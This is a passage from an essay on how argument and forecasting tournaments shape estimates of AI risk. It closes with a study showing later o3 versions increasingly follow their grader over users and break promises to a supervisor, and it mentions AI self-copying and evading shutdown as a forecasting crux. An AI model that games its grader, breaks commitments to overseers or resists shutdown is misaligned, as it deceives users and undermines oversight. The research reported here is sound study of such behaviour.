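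The answer format can change people's estimates of small probabilities. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the forecasters in the institute's tournament less, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities.

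A single probability can also hide how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Averaging the two gives 5/12, but anyone who hears only "5/12" won't know that looking at those three sides would reveal the exact chance.

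Contrary reasons and premortems can suggest which way to move an estimate, but a person usually needs past cases to decide how far. Few such cases exist for advanced AI, and people choose different ones. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics in the 2023 project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which often led to the extinction of large mammals. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they suggest very different risks.

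Finally, people in a small field often share assumptions. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Averaging doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, and comparing several drafts of one's own reasoning won't reveal a crux that is in all of them.

### The persuasion tournament

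*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new generation of tournaments, argued that long-term debates tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that scoring and payment would help. They recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

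The organisers could score short-term forecasts against outcomes, but not forecasts for 2100, so on the long-term questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. They also offered bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate. Rewarding people for predicting one another gives them a reason to listen, but they can predict the group's forecasts accurately even when those forecasts are wrong.

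The table shows the final median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years.

| | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the institute's announcement, this was true even of the most active participants.

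Superforecasters converged on some questions about when advanced AI would arrive, but AI experts did not. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts rose by 35%. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the AI experts' roughly tripled. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people could have caused the increases. The superforecasters' convergence is more reliable, but it doesn't show that they converged on the right answer.

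Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It would be less puzzling, they say, if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when an embarrassing result was less likely. In support, they note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

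The first finding can be explained without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the next eighty. The second finding is better evidence of bias, because it concerns the other participants' views, which were a matter of fact.

Participants have suggested a simpler explanation, which is that they didn't argue very much. In comments on the announcement, one recalls that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. His dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous. Another wanted to arrange calls to discuss assumptions because he doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

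### The questions that now have answers

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did much better than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

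| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer every time, giving each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and together favour the experts by only about two to four times. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

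On climate technology, the superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

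Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

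The people who forecast best about 2024 did not agree about 2100. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

None of this shows whether four months of argument made anyone more accurate, because the review compares groups of people and simple rules. To judge the effect of the discussion, we would need to compare the accuracy of the same people's forecasts from before and after it, preferably alongside forecasts from similar people who hadn't taken part.

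### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The 2023 project was a better test of whether people had simply failed to engage. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. The organisers found these experts through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

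For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side tried to find short-term questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change its estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Median estimate of that chance | At the start | At the end |
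|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that the changes they did make weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

Waiting for the outcome would reveal little about which group's estimate was right. Suppose someone thinks the two final estimates are equally likely to be right, and humanity then reaches 2100 without such a catastrophe. That outcome had a probability of 99.88% on the sceptics' estimate and 80% on the concerned group's. The ratio is only 1.25, so this person should raise the probability that the sceptics' estimate is right from 50% to 56%.

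The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups hadn't tried hard enough or didn't understand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the point that group's own summary began with, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. An ideological Turing test is meant to catch omissions like this.

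Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants, or around 5%.

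Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups differed much more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

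The fourth explanation was that the groups have different general worldviews. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

An invented calculation shows how this could produce a large gap with no large crux. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps. Someone who gives each step a 77% chance puts the catastrophe at 0.77⁶, or about 21%, while someone who gives each step a one-in-three chance puts it at about 0.14%. If both then learn that the first step has happened, their estimates rise to 27% and 0.41%, which widens the gap in percentage points. Learning about a step would bring them together only if it showed that the step can't happen, because both estimates would then fall to zero.

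Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This may be sensible if the peers are well informed, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a good argument could circulate for years without changing any estimates.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't always change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Similarly, the 2023 project barely changed the participants' estimates but gave them a much clearer account of what they disagreed about.

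Views have shifted since then. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) follows a panel of forecasters through repeated surveys about how important AI will be. In the first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest outcome (38%). By the eighth, they most often chose "technology of the century" (43%). The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. AI improved quickly between these surveys, and the sceptics in the 2023 project had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But the surveys don't show what changed people's minds, and forecasters can believe AI is important without believing it is dangerous.

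### Arguing without keeping score

People who work on alignment more often argue without scoring. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a series of conversations about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The last was between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In it, Shah tried to summarise an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo. Shah sent his draft to both of them.

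Yudkowsky and Ngo both found mistakes in Shah's summary of their discussion. Shah had described one line of reasoning as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky replied that he had tailored it to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised different things for someone else. Shah also wrote that Ngo thought narrow AI systems could save the world but couldn't destroy it. Ngo didn't believe this, and he hadn't meant "narrow" systems. When Yudkowsky called one of Ngo's points "just not plausible", Ngo had to ask whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the point or Shah's summary of it.

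Shah knew the subject well and was trying to be fair, yet his steelman still needed these corrections. Anyone who writes a steelman without showing it to the other side risks similar mistakes. Shah also asked Yudkowsky whether refuting the argument would greatly change his overall view (in effect, whether it was a crux) or make almost no difference because he had several others. A lone researcher can ask the same question about their own arguments.

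Shah thought the original debate had neglected a major crux, which was whether fairly limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people. He expected AI to improve gradually and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change in how AI systems reason. They could have turned this disagreement into forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do by certain dates.

Ngo complained that Yudkowsky's idea of "consequentialism", meaning planning by considering outcomes, might be too vague to predict anything. He asked for impressive predictions people had made with it in advance, and compared this to asking people to bet. Yudkowsky objected that some good ideas, such as probability theory, are useful for organising what we know even if they don't produce bold predictions. He also thought optimists described future AI so abstractly that they could imagine a powerful system when asked what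 it could do and a harmless one when asked whether it was safe.

Each wanted the other to be more specific. A tournament forces people to be specific, but it can leave out the ideas that matter most to them because nobody knows how to turn those ideas into questions. The conversations recorded these ideas in detail but gave readers no score for judging who was right.

### From arguing with others to arguing alone

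These projects tested argument between people, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who argues with herself. In some ways she is worse off, since she has no opponent to tell her that she has misunderstood the other side, as Ngo told Shah he had. Eight weeks of argument with real opponents barely moved the participants' estimates of AI risk, so an afternoon of arguing alone seems unlikely to move hers more.

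But someone arguing with herself also avoids some of the obstacles. One tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, and she has no team because she works alone.

Both projects measured how far people changed their estimates, which doesn't show whether the new estimates were closer to the truth. The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% was a small improvement if the sceptics are right, but a small mistake if the group was right at the start. Neither project had a comparison group that spent the same number of hours reading alone.

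If an alignment researcher published a critique of her own work and then changed her estimate, she would show open-mindedness, but her case would be weak evidence that self-criticism works. We would also need to know about researchers who did the same and ended up further from the truth.

A change of research plan can be easier to judge. Højmark and colleagues describe one in their study of models and graders. They had planned to train a model on invented documents about its grader's preferences and see whether its behaviour changed. They tested this method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, a user or OpenAI's leadership, and the method failed to tell these models apart. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership approved of EU law, and adopted the style.

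The researchers therefore redesigned the experiment so that two authorities always disagreed in the documents. They could find the flaw in their method without relying on imagination because they had built test cases whose answers they knew.

### The result for the researcher's claim

The redesigned experiment settled whether later versions of a model would side with their grader against their users more often than earlier versions, as the imagined alignment researcher had claimed.

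Højmark and colleagues studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whether the model followed the grader's preference or the users'.

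The tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the early versions to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed little when the documents set two of these three against each other.

The researchers found a similar pattern in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

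| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The documents shifted the early version by 16 points and the late one by 78. In this test, though, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, so the result supports the researcher's claim only indirectly.

Her claim was true on average, but she had carelessly left out which tests would count. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was clear for every pairing that involved the grader. On the other two, it was smaller, and for some pairings uncertain or slightly negative. Someone determined to call the claim false could have pointed to those results.

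The table scores the estimates from the worked example.

| Estimate | Brier score, claim true | Brier score if it had been false |
|---|---|---|
| Her first estimate, 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| After the steelman, 33% | 0.4489 | 0.1089 |
| Average of five chatbot forecasts, 37% | 0.3969 | 0.1369 |
| After listing contrary reasons, 40% | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| Average after the four steps, 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
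| Retreat to 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Her colleague's estimate, 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The 45% estimate scored better than the 30% estimate, but this doesn't show that dialectical bootstrapping is a better method than the others. Every exercise had raised her estimate, so when the claim proved true, the estimate that had risen most scored best. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored better than all of them. If the claim had proved false, the ranking would have been reversed.

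Her colleague's excellent score also calls for caution. He expected later versions to side with the grader more often because they would be better at identifying what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues considered related explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer and so recall more of them, but concluded that none adequately explains the rise. He may have been right for mostly the wrong reason, and a Brier score doesn't measure the reasoning behind a forecast.

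The premortem would have helped her most, even though it didn't change her estimate. All of her own estimates were below her threshold of 50%, so she would have turned down the project on graders whichever one she used. But after the premortem, she added a two-month comparison of early and late versions to the programme she chose instead. If the comparison had worked as she hoped, she would have discovered the problem in the spring, before the paper came out in July.

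### Using questions that get answers

Her claim went from open to settled in about half a year. Other claims in alignment research will also be settled, and together they could provide a test of whether structured argument has improved judgments of AI risk, which a single claim can't provide.

Suppose a group of researchers collects claims that experiments are likely to settle within a year. For each claim, a researcher privately writes down a probability. A coin toss then decides whether she spends the next half hour arguing with herself or reading about the subject. Afterward, she writes down a second probability. When the results arrive, the group compares how much each activity improved her scores. The group uses a coin toss because researchers who could choose would probably argue with themselves most about the claims they found hardest.

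This would take many claims. Imagine that they are all like the researcher's, that arguing moves every estimate from 30% to 45%, and that 45% of the claims turn out to be true, so the exercise makes her perfectly calibrated. Using the gain and loss calculated earlier for that move, the average improvement is

0.45 × 0.1875 − 0.55 × 0.1125 = 0.0225,

but the standard deviation from one claim to the next is about 0.149. For the average improvement to be twice its standard error, she needs

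(2 × 0.149 / 0.0225)² ≈ 176

independent claims. Comparing the exercise with half an hour of reading would take more, because the reading might help too. Asking a thousand people about the same ten claims wouldn't solve the problem, for the reason Fiechter gave about experiments with few questions. Nor would collecting 176 claims about the same model, since one surprise could settle many of them at once.

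Forecasters already collect some suitable questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people predicted a year of AI developments, and more of the persuasion tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Most of these questions are about what AI can do and how people use it. Someone would have to write more questions like the one about graders and decide in advance which tests will count.

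A technique that passed such a test might still fail on the questions people care about most. Claims that get answers within a year are the ones researchers already know how to test, and in the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy about the near future was almost unrelated to their views on 2100. But if a technique couldn't improve estimates even on claims that can be checked, we would have little reason to trust it on the rest.
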